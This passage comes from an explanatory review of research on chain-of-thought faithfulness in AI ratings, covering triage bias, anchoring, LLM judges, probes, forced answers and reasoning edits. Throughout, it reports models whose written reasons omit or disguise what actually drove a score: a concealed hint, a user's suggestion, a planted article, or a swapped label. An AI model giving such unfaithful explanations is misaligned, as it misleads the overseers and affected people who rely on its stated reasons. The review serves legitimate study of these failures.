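|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 57.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 63.9% |

The two descriptions in a pair differ only in name and gender, so removing those details leaves two identical texts. Any change in the middle column must therefore come from running the same prompt twice, although Young and Matthews treat the column as a test of whether hiding demographics reduces bias. They set the models to choose the most probable token every time, but this does not make replies fully repeatable in practice.

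The middle column can be read as a baseline for how often each model changes its rating when the text stays the same. DeepSeek and Mistral changed their ratings about as often for identical texts as for gender-swapped ones, and Nemotron changed its ratings more often for identical texts. Only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano clearly changed theirs more often when the gender changed. The comparison is not exact, because a model may be more or less stable when the patient's details are missing. The researchers reran identical full descriptions only for Gemini, on a different hosting service, and 2 of 499 ratings changed.

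The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should lower the woman's rating as often as the man's. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2% of all pairs and the man less urgent in about 3.8%, a ratio of 2.15 to 1. Among patients with chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. When DeepSeek rated the descriptions without name, age or gender, the ratio was 1.00, as expected from noise alone. So gender influenced DeepSeek's ratings, but in far fewer than 12% of pairs. Telling the model to ignore demographics only reduced the ratio to 2.12.

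Step-by-step reasoning increased the number of rating changes in four of the five models. Gemini was the exception only because it put 93% of patients in the most urgent level, leaving few ratings that could change. Some of the increase in the other models may be noise, since a longer reply gives small differences more chances to build up, and nobody ran identical texts with this prompt to check. But noise can't explain all of it. With reasoning, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 33% of pairs and the man in about 24.5%, so the gap roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1-Nano, whose ratings showed no clear difference between the man and the woman under the standard prompt, now rated the man less urgent more often.

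### A study in which reasoning reduced bias

*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, an earlier study by Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), reached the opposite conclusion using a small public sample from the same hospital database. They wrote twelve versions of each patient, combining two sexes with six racial categories, and compared the average urgency that seven models gave each group. Without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a gap of two-thirds of a level. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap fell to less than a quarter of a level. Claude 3 Sonnet's gap between men and women fell from 0.27 to 0.03. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant differences.

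Lee and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that reasoning "consistently" reduces bias. Claude 3 Haiku still rated women as significantly more urgent when it reasoned. GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly across combinations of sex and race only when it reasoned.

Part of the disagreement could come from what the two studies measured. If a model rates the woman less urgent in a quarter of pairs and the man less urgent in another quarter, the ratings differ in half the pairs, but the averages for women and men stay equal. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Young and Matthews also compared the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels. The gap between those shares also grew with reasoning in four of five models. DeepSeek's gap rose from 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

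The prompts and models probably matter more. The two studies had no model in common, and the *EQUITRIAGE* reasoning prompt worked badly overall, lowering all five models' agreement with the hospital's own ratings and leaving Gemini with almost none. Young and Matthews suspect that listing risk factors one by one led the models to treat each as a reason for more urgency. Sample size may also have contributed, since Lee and colleagues relied on significance tests, which can miss small differences in a small sample. Reasoning can evidently reduce or increase the influence of gender, and a hospital would have to test its own model and prompt to find out which.

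Both studies show that the ratings were influenced, but neither analyzed the justifications, so they don't show that the justifications left anything out. Young and Matthews asked for a justification with every rating, so they could have searched the replies for mentions of gender. They would probably have found few in the step-by-step replies, because the step-by-step prompt told the models to assess the main complaint, the vital signs and the expected resources before choosing a level. A model that followed these instructions exactly would have no step at which to mention gender, however much gender affected the result. The closest evidence of omission in medicine remains the study by Bürger and colleagues, in which the patient's sex influenced many diagnoses but the reasoning almost never mentioned it.

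### Irrelevant numbers

Ratings can also shift toward a number unrelated to the case, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, a loan applicant's score may move toward a reference number in the file or a colleague's score for a different applicant.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on 100 estimation questions. For 60 of them, they first asked whether the true value was higher or lower than some number, and then asked for an estimate. They collected 100 answers with a high number and 100 with a low one, and measured the pull as

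|median after high number − median after low number| / |high number − low number|

An index of 0 means the number made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did. If a lender's model gave a median score of 60 after seeing 20 and 78 after seeing 80, the index would be 18/60, or 0.3. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant.

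The other 40 questions came after an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. Here the researchers counted a question as anchored if the statement changed the estimates significantly and by more than 20% on average. Over all 100 questions, the share anchored ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in thinking mode to about 60% for the smallest model. The irrelevant statements had less effect on the larger models, anchoring 5% of questions for Qwen3 and 15% for DeepSeek-R1.

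An irrelevant statement might also change an answer regardless of the number it contains. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) ruled this out by using a control prompt with a row of X's in place of the number. Compared with that control, a high slot-machine number raised the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 20% of the range of options, and a low one lowered it by 14%. The models answered with a single letter, so there was no explanation to check.

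A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can measure how much an earlier number pulls a 0–100 score without collecting hundreds of answers. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, computed the probability p of each whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 and took the expected answer, 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀. Comparing the expected answers after a high and a low number avoids sampling noise, so it can reveal shifts too small to see in a few replies. High numbers mostly raised the expected answer in the six small, older models he tested, though by very different amounts.

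#### Does the reasoning mention the number?

Only Huang and colleagues, among these researchers, searched the reasoning for the number. They used a language model to find explicit mentions of it in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and found fewer on questions where the number had little effect. We would expect this if the reasoning were at least partly faithful. But for most of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 had just said whether the true value was higher or lower than the number, so it had an obvious reason to mention it. It could also write something like "the user asked about 2,500" without acknowledging that 2,500 changed its estimate.

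They also concluded that reasoning helps, because the two reasoning models had the lowest shares of anchored questions. But the margin was small, with DeepSeek-R1 at 25% and GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning first, at 27%. The models also differed in size and training, which could account for a gap this small.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made a more controlled comparison. He gave seven models short management scenarios with numbered answer options and collected ten answers to every version. Some scenarios included an irrelevant number. He compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer directly, and ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off. He also varied the limit on reasoning length and recorded how many tokens each model used.

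All seven models shifted their answers toward the irrelevant number, by an average of 16% of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect, but the range of lengths was narrow. Claude averaged at most 620 tokens no matter how high the limit was, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned for longer but often ignored the limit. The experiment therefore can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

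Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios where he tested it, but only from about 16% of the scale to about 15%, and the reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). He did not analyze the reasoning, but a keyword search would find no omissions in replies that followed the instruction, because each would contain the irrelevant number. The number would still have most of its effect on the answer, and the model might not mention that effect. Counting mentions can therefore make an explanation seem more faithful than it is.

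### Acceptable reasons for an unacceptable influence

A model's written reasons can also cite a more respectable influence in place of the real one. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for this in models that judge other models' writing. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document, chose the better one or called a tie, and explained the choice in a few sentences. In most of the experiments, the two summaries had the same content in different words. The researchers then added labels saying that a language model had written one summary and an older program the other, swapped the labels, or attached a meaningless badge.

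Some explanations changed to suit the labels even when the verdict stayed the same. When the labels were swapped, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations used language that fitted the false label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 10% or less of the other three models'. The summaries had not changed, so these explanations can't all be describing them.

In another experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Depending on the model, 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, for example by praising detail. Asking the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised the share to between 48% and 70%. A list of approved criteria may give a judge more acceptable terms for whatever influenced it. Making the judges record quoted evidence before scoring reduced the share to between 15% and 26%.

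These percentages are rough, because the researchers report no confidence intervals and used automated text comparison to decide which explanations matched. Their figure for the average change in an explanation under different labels, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, looks wrong. By their formula, (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, the similarity would have to be about −0.5 to −0.6, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The same measure gave only 0.14 to 0.18 in the padding experiment.

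The judges also gave verdicts rather than numerical ratings, but the same substitution could easily happen with a loan rating. Suppose age adds six points to the score, but the justification cites "a limited credit history". Younger people do tend to have shorter histories, so the reason sounds legitimate and may even be true of this applicant. A reader looking for the word "age" wouldn't find it. The lender could detect the substitution by changing only the age, keeping the length of the credit history fixed, and checking whether the score still moves by six points.

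### Brevity and omission

One objection to all of these tests is that every short explanation leaves something out, so counting any omission as a failure would fail every model. That is true of small, uncontroversial factors. If the purpose of the loan, home repairs, lowers the score by half a point, a justification that omits it misleads nobody. But in the example, the justification omits age, which adds six points, and mentions a long record with one employer, which takes off only three. Lack of space can't explain why it includes the smaller influence and leaves out the larger one. Space didn't seem to be the problem in Anthropic's hint study either, where reasoning that concealed a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

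Whether the reasoning should mention a factor depends on what the factor is as well as how much it moved the rating. A lender may have promised to ignore age, or the law may require it to. An applicant would then want to know if her age moved the rating by even two points, although the same effect from her monthly income would hardly be worth mentioning. The task matters too. A triage nurse expects a patient's age to affect urgency and would not feel misled if the reasoning left this unstated, but would object if changing the patient's first name changed the rating.

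A single omission rate can hide this distinction. As Young recounts, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most of its omissions therefore concerned hints that had helped it. Young's own results are less reassuring, because the twelve models tested acknowledged the influence of an answer suggested by the user only 53.9% of the time. In lending, the equivalent would be a loan officer pasting in the application and adding, "This one looks risky to me." If the score rises and the only reasons given are missed payments and debt, a manager reading them later will think that the model and the officer reached the same view independently.

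## Is the number settled before the reasoning is written?

An omission test compares a finished rating with a finished text, so it can't show when the model settled on the rating. Suppose the model writes the three loan sentences before giving the score of 72. It may have reached 72 while writing about missed payments, debt and job tenure. Or the application alone may have determined the score, so that almost any reasoning would have ended near 72. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by reading the model's internal activations with a probe, or by making the model answer without reasoning.

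### Probes

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations (4,096 per layer in Llama-2-7B). People can't interpret these lists by eye, so researchers use a probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained to predict one quantity from them.

To build one, the lender would run the model on, say, 2,000 past applications. For each application, it would save the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, then let the model finish and record the score. A regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that bring

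w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

as close as possible to the recorded scores, where each h is one activation. Finally, the lender tests the probe on new applications. If it predicts their scores well, the activations contained information about the score before the model wrote any reasoning.

Predicting the score from the model's activations before the reasoning is written does not prove that the model has already settled on a score. The activations also contain information from the application, so the probe might predict a likely score from income and debt even if the language model had not yet computed one. Researchers reduce this risk by keeping probes very simple and by checking how well the application text alone predicts the score.

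Probe results also depend on where in the reasoning the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose whether to act or abstain, used probes to predict the decision at four points in the reasoning. Through the first three quarters, the ROC-AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, hardly better than the 0.63 from the text alone. At the end it rose to 0.98. By then the model may already have written its decision, in which case the probe is only detecting what the text states.

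### Forced answers

Forcing an answer doesn't require access to the model's activations. The researcher gives the model the application, an empty reasoning section and the opening of an answer, such as "Risk score:", so that the next tokens must be the score. Comparing these scores with the ones the model gives after reasoning shows how much the reasoning changes them. Instead of sampling a score, the researcher can compute the expected score, as Valencia-Clavijo did for anchoring. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes computing it immediately after the prompt.

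A researcher can also cut a model's real reasoning off partway to see when the answer appears, but the interruption itself can spoil the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave 100 addition problems to two versions of Olmo-3-7B from different stages of its training. Each version continued from its own reasoning and from the other's.

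| When the model had to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 98–99% |
| After two-thirds of the reasoning | 17–22% |
| After all of the reasoning | 89–96% |

The model could still add, but a half-finished calculation probably biases its answer toward the partial results already written. A wrong answer halfway through therefore doesn't show that the right one was unavailable.

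Reasoning can override an answer that the model could have given at once, so a right answer at the start doesn't show that the final answer was settled either. On ten problems, both versions could give the right sum without reasoning, but the earlier version had reasoned its way to a wrong one. When Dalton gave both versions this faulty reasoning, the earlier version repeated the wrong sum all ten times and the later version seven times.

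### Readable but unused

A probe can also find a quantity that the model doesn't use. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a task that required tracking nested brackets. Probes recovered the nesting depth with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems.

Researchers test whether a model uses a quantity by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. Dalton tried this with the digit that addition carries from one column to the next. Before the reasoning began, probes were 71% to 74% accurate at predicting whether a column would receive a carry, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common outcome. But shifting the activations in the direction the probe had learned was no better at producing the altered answer than shifting them in random directions.

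*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar for true-or-false answers. Changing some of the features a probe relied on altered the probe's reading but not the model's answer, while changing a smaller set altered both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that some of the information that can be read from a model is left over from earlier processing.

Whether a probe can read a quantity from a model's activations doesn't show whether the model uses that quantity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In its last layer, probes could read the count from parts of the activations that no longer affected the prediction. In its middle layers, replacing activations changed the prediction even where probes could read little about the count.

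In the lender's case, a probe might recover the applicant's age almost perfectly because the age is on the form, but that would not show that age affected the score.

### A forecasting model without its reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on stated probabilities. The researchers work at Goodfire, which studies model internals, and at Eternis, which built the forecasting models they tested. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed them.

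Each question required a short answer, such as the name of a court or a stadium, and a probability from 0 to 1 that the answer was correct. Most prompts in the main test set included news articles. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, answered every question ten times with reasoning and ten times without. The table gives the average confidence in each condition and how often the forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning.

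| Questions | Rank correlation of confidence | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set, and by less on the other two.

A rank correlation of 0.90 means that the model's confidence put the questions in much the same order with and without reasoning. Reasoning didn't systematically raise or lower confidence. But confidence on individual questions can still change when the correlation is high. If a lender's forced scores were spread evenly from 5 to 95, reasoning could move many applicants' scores by ten points and the correlation would still be about 0.90.

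The 67% is hard to judge without knowing how often two runs with reasoning give different answers. In a separate test of the 8-billion-parameter model, only 66% of the runs on a question gave its most common answer, even at the least random setting. The share was lower at the setting the researchers used for their other experiments. If the larger model varies as much, some of the mismatches in the table come from chance, and reasoning changed fewer answers than the remaining 33% suggests.

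Reasoning raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely on about two-thirds of the questions. When the answer forced before reasoning was wrong, the answer after reasoning was correct in 4% of cases and the same wrong answer in 72%.

The researchers divided the questions by how widely the forced answers were spread. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% where the model put nearly all its probability on one answer, from 35% to 39% in the middle group, and from 9% to 13% in the most uncertain group. The gains in the last two groups were equal, although the researchers conclude that reasoning helps only in the middle group. The three gains average over 3 points, compared with 1.9 overall, so differences this small deserve little weight.

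The confidence hardly changed even though the answer changed on a third of the questions. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that stated confidence mainly reflects how hard a question is. The model can often estimate that difficulty from the prompt, which would explain why this particular number is available so early.

### Removing and planting news articles

Forced answers show when a number is available, but not whether the reasoning describes what produced it. Sarfati and colleagues tested the second question separately on the 8-billion-parameter model, which Eternis had trained from Qwen3-8B. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions that came with articles, which gave 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts. They averaged the stated probability over three replies to each prompt.

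They measured how much the reasoning changed by averaging two scores of how similar two texts are. One score divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Two texts of 80 distinct words each, with 60 in common, would score 60/100, or 0.6. The other score compares sequences of characters. The researchers counted the reasoning as changed only if replies with and without the article were less similar than replies to the same prompt.

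The size of the change in the forecast had a correlation of only 0.215 with the change in the text. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 pairs, and in 107 of those (23%) this measure showed no change in the text. The researchers treat these as cases in which an article influenced the forecast without the text reflecting it.

However, word overlap is a crude measure of what a text claims. Changing "strong evidence" to "weak evidence" alters only one word but reverses the stated weight of the evidence. A model can also reword an entire paragraph without changing its reasons.

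Random variation between runs is a bigger problem. Suppose single forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Two averages of three replies would then differ by more than 5 points in about 35% of pairs even if the articles had no effect, and the observed share is also 35% (460 of 1,303). The researchers aimed to separate these shifts from ordinary sampling variation, but they report no such comparison for the forecasts. If many of the 460 shifts were noise, we shouldn't expect the text to change with them, and the 23% is too high. The rule for texts errs in the other direction, because replies vary enough that a text unaffected by the removal would still count as changed about half the time. The true rate of silent influence could be well above or below 23%.

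The forecasts also differ from a loan score because the stated probability is the model's confidence in its own answer, which can change. If removing an article turned "Warsaw, 0.6" into "Prague, 0.6", the study would record no change in the forecast. A default-risk score always refers to the same event, so the lender wouldn't have this problem.

In a second experiment, the researchers instead added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the articles and judged whether the reasoning cited them. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. On only 12 questions (2.5%), it adopted the evidence without mentioning the article in any of three replies. Of the 1,227 individual replies that an article influenced, 46 (3.8%) did not mention it, which is the more relevant rate for someone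 who receives only one forecast.

In this experiment, a model can easily be open about the article's influence, because the article is presented as evidence and a good forecaster would cite it. When an article is removed, the model can't cite it, and the remaining articles may repeat much of what it reported. A model may be less open about using an applicant's age, because it may have learned in training that a lender should not consider age.

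### What the probe added

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. When they removed or added an article, the size of the change in the probe's estimate correlated at 0.565 with the size of the change in the stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases in which the text had not changed. The researchers therefore call the probe a lie detector.

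That name overstates what the probe shows. Comparing the two stated probabilities is enough to show that a forecast moved, and the probe doesn't identify the article responsible or show that the text concealed it. The probe would probably also track a forecast that moved by chance, because it reads activations from the replies themselves. Comparing 0.565 with the text's 0.215 is also unfair, because the first figure covers both removed and planted articles and the second covers only removed ones.

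The probe results on confidence are more convincing. When the 8-billion-parameter model stated a confidence of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe. The stated probabilities and the probe were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with ROC-AUCs of about 0.76. A probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, did just as well. The reasoning apparently added little information about whether the answer would be right.

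All of the tests with articles used one model, and the forced answers came from a larger model from the same family. The study therefore doesn't show that any single model both settles its forecasts early and leaves influential articles out of its reasoning.

### Numbers inside a model

A rating has to exist in some form before the model writes its last digit. Piskorz and colleagues used a two-part probe to read the numbers that Llama-2-7B was about to write. One part predicted the order of magnitude and was right more than 90% of the time. The other predicted the value within that range. For number series between −1 and 1, the probe missed the model's average answer by about 0.08, which would be 4 points on a 0–100 scale. Using the average of the series as the prediction missed by about 0.19, or 9 points.

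So when a model writes the 7 of 72, its activations may already contain a fair estimate of the whole number. But Llama wrote no reasoning in this task, so the result shows that a model can form an estimate before writing the first digit, but not whether it can do so before writing several paragraphs of reasoning.

Activations can also hold numbers more precisely than the model's answers suggest. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger, with one written in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² or 580). Seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the same models' activations were right 94% to 99% of the time. The researchers caution that they did not test how the models use this information when answering.

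*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ratings. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models with 27 billion parameters rated news summaries from 1 to 5. Probes trained on experts' ratings usually agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did. For coherence, Gemma's scores had an agreement of 0.50 with the experts, compared with 0.68 for the probe, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For factual consistency, Gemma's scores did better than the probe, at 0.64 against 0.56.

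We can't conclude that the models had formed better ratings than they reported, because the probes learned the experts' standards from the experts' ratings, while the models had only a prompt. On fluency, both models agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance. The prompt's criteria included having no formatting problems, and every summary was in lowercase, so the models may have marked the summaries down for that.

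The forecasting probe has the same limitation, because its training labels recorded which answers were correct, not the confidence the model stated. To test whether a number is settled early, a probe has to predict the model's own output.

### Answers that form early and late

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested whether probes could predict a model's final answer to a yes-or-no question from the last token before its reasoning. The five models tested had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

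| Task | ROC-AUC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning tended to help most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, was right 65% of the time without reasoning and 90% of the time with it.

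The researchers then shifted the activations toward the opposite answer. This flipped many answers, more than equally large shifts in random directions did. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit, as when a model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers kept shifting the activations while the model reasoned, so the experiment doesn't prove that the state before the reasoning had fixed the answer. The answers rarely flipped in a model trained to reason at length.

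The same contrast between tasks appears in much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, forced answers and a second model that read the reasoning so far to predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to multiple-choice questions. On questions that mostly needed recall, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved as the reasoning went on. On these questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed the answer at almost exactly the same pace as the probe, while some gap remained between the two in GPT-OSS.

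Even when an answer forms during the reasoning, the model may write much of the text after that point. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that the answer often became stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

#### Multi-step arithmetic

The clearest evidence that answers form during the reasoning comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", in which the model must find B before A. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe could read the value of A in only 18% of problems before the reasoning began, but in all of them during the reasoning.

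Kudo and colleagues then tested whether the model used what the probes had read. They copied activations from a second problem into the first and checked whether the model gave the second problem's answer. It often did when they replaced activations from the reasoning, but rarely when they replaced activations from the problem statement. The final answer therefore depended on the calculation in the reasoning. (Researchers can also edit the written steps themselves, which is a separate test.)

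*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) supports the same conclusion with grade-school word problems. When forced to answer after their first step, two Qwen 2.5 models were right on fewer than 5% of the problems that they eventually solved.

Dalton's models, by contrast, answered almost every addition problem without reasoning, so an answer can form early even in arithmetic. The timing depends on whether the model needs to write down intermediate results to reach the answer.

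### Which kind of task is a risk rating?

Scoring a loan seems closer to recalling a fact than to solving Kudo and colleagues' equations. The application lists the important facts directly, and their link to default is common knowledge. The model doesn't have to work out one fact before another, as it has to find B before A in the equations. It can probably estimate the risk roughly from one reading of the form. The forecasting study supports this, since its task also combined several pieces of evidence into one number.

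Some ratings require steps that depend on each other. For example, the model has to work out what share of income goes to debt before it can judge whether that share is high. If the lender supplied a formula with several stages, the score might well form during the reasoning, as the answers did in the arithmetic experiments.

Reasoning can also move a rating without such steps, as it did in the housing survey and the triage studies, so the rating is most likely settled partly before the reasoning and partly during it. Suppose the lender forces a score many times before any reasoning and gets an average of 66, while the average after reasoning is 72. Reading the application would account for most of the score, and the reasoning would add about six points. None of the studies that used probes or forced answers tested loan or triage ratings, so the real proportions could be quite different and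 may vary between applicants.

### An early number can have a true explanation

Suppose instead that the forced score is also 72. Then the three sentences did nothing to produce the number, but they may still be faithful, because the factors they name could have moved the score while the model was reading the application. The lender can check this by changing one detail at a time and forcing a score for each version. If removing the missed payments lowers the forced score more than any other change, they were the strongest factor, regardless of when the model wrote about them.

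An early number contradicts an explanation that describes how the model made up its mind. Suppose the reasoning read, "This first looks like a 60, but the missed payments push it up to 72." If the model would have given 72 from the start, that change never took place. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when it reads as undecided although the model is already confident of its answer. But they also found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in replies where the probe's reading shifted substantially, so some of these descriptions do reflect real uncertainty. The loan justification doesn't describe how the model made up its mind, so an early 72 would not contradict it.

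If the score were settled before the reasoning was written, the written reasons would have had no part in producing it, which is a reason to trust them less. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases in which a model reasoned soundly and took the decisive fact into account, but then gave an answer it had settled on earlier, which ignored that fact. A careful reader can notice this mismatch when the answer is yes or no, but it is much harder to notice with a loan score, because the reasons don't determine one particular number.

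## Does changing the reasoning change the number?

Making the model give a score before it reasons shows how the reasoning as a whole affects the score, but not which parts the model uses. To test individual parts, researchers edit the reasoning and have the model answer from the edited version. If the lender changes "43 percent" to "13 percent" in the loan justification and the average score falls from 72 to 64, the model was using that figure.

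### Ways to edit the reasoning

These tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cut reasoning short, inserted errors into it and paraphrased it. Later studies also replaced it with other reasoning. The table shows each edit applied to the loan reply, with the three sentences placed before the score.

| Edit | In the loan example | What a changed score would indicate |
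|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Keep only the sentence on missed payments | The later sentences affect the score |
| Insert an error | Write that debts take 13 percent of income | The model uses that figure |
| Paraphrase | Give the same reasons in other words | The wording matters as well as the content |
| Replace the reasoning | Paste in the sentences about a safer applicant | The text affects the score even when the application stays the same |

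When the lender inserts an error, the model usually rewrites the rest of its reasoning, so the score may also change by chance. The lender therefore needs a control in which the model continues from the same point with the original sentence in place. The lender also has to remove any sentence that states the score, because the model could copy the score from it.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. When the researchers inserted errors into it, the tasks ranked in almost the same order by how much the answers depended on the reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the model probably wasn't storing useful information in its choice of words. Replacing the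 reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that extra processing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps.

Reasoning can change answers without improving them. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than answers to any other questions tested except algebra. So even if a lender's scores predict defaults no better with reasoning, the reasoning may still affect the scores.

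### When models rely on their text

Models tend to rely on their reasoning more when a task is hard for them. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model.

Jia and Mu (2026) found the same pattern in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then had Gemma-2-9B continue from the altered step. The model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

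Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to the difficulty of the task, and less than 1% to the type of edit. But the type of edit made a large difference on at least one task, multi-step arithmetic, where altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time and altered statements at most about 24% of the time. The lender should therefore test both types of edit, for example by changing "43 percent" in one test and "leaving little room for a new loan" in another.

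Training also affects how much a model's answer changes when its reasoning is changed. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the visible reasoning of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 with random reasoning and kept the question the same. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model and task | Own reasoning | Random reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8% | 99.4% |
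| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-4 ignored bad reasoning on tasks it could do without any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a newer model, could probably do most of the additions unaided, but it usually followed the random steps anyway, so a model can depend on text it doesn't need.

DeepSeek-R1 also writes a long chain of thought before its visible reasoning. When Fu and colleagues randomized only the chain of thought, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on every task. The visible steps still contained a complete solution, so this result doesn't rule out that the chain of thought helped the model write them.

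Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models depend more on their reasoning, and that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's reasoning) does not. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025), distilled models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. A model that is usually right from the start will seldom change its answer, but it may still follow bad reasoning that someone else supplies. The tasks also differed, with mathematics and formal logic in one study and mostly commonsense and analytical questions in the other.

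None of these experiments edited the reasoning behind a numerical risk rating. Rating a loan application is probably easy for a leading model, which suggests that the rating would depend little on the written reasoning. But a risk rating, unlike a sum, has no obviously correct answer for the model to return to after a misleading sentence, so edits might change it more easily.

### Edits that the model repairs

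Models rarely misread 43 percent as 13 percent, so inserting that error into the written reasoning puts them in an unusual situation. If the risk score stays at 72 after the edit, the model may never have used the sentence, or it may have used the original sentence but disregarded the edited one because of the error.

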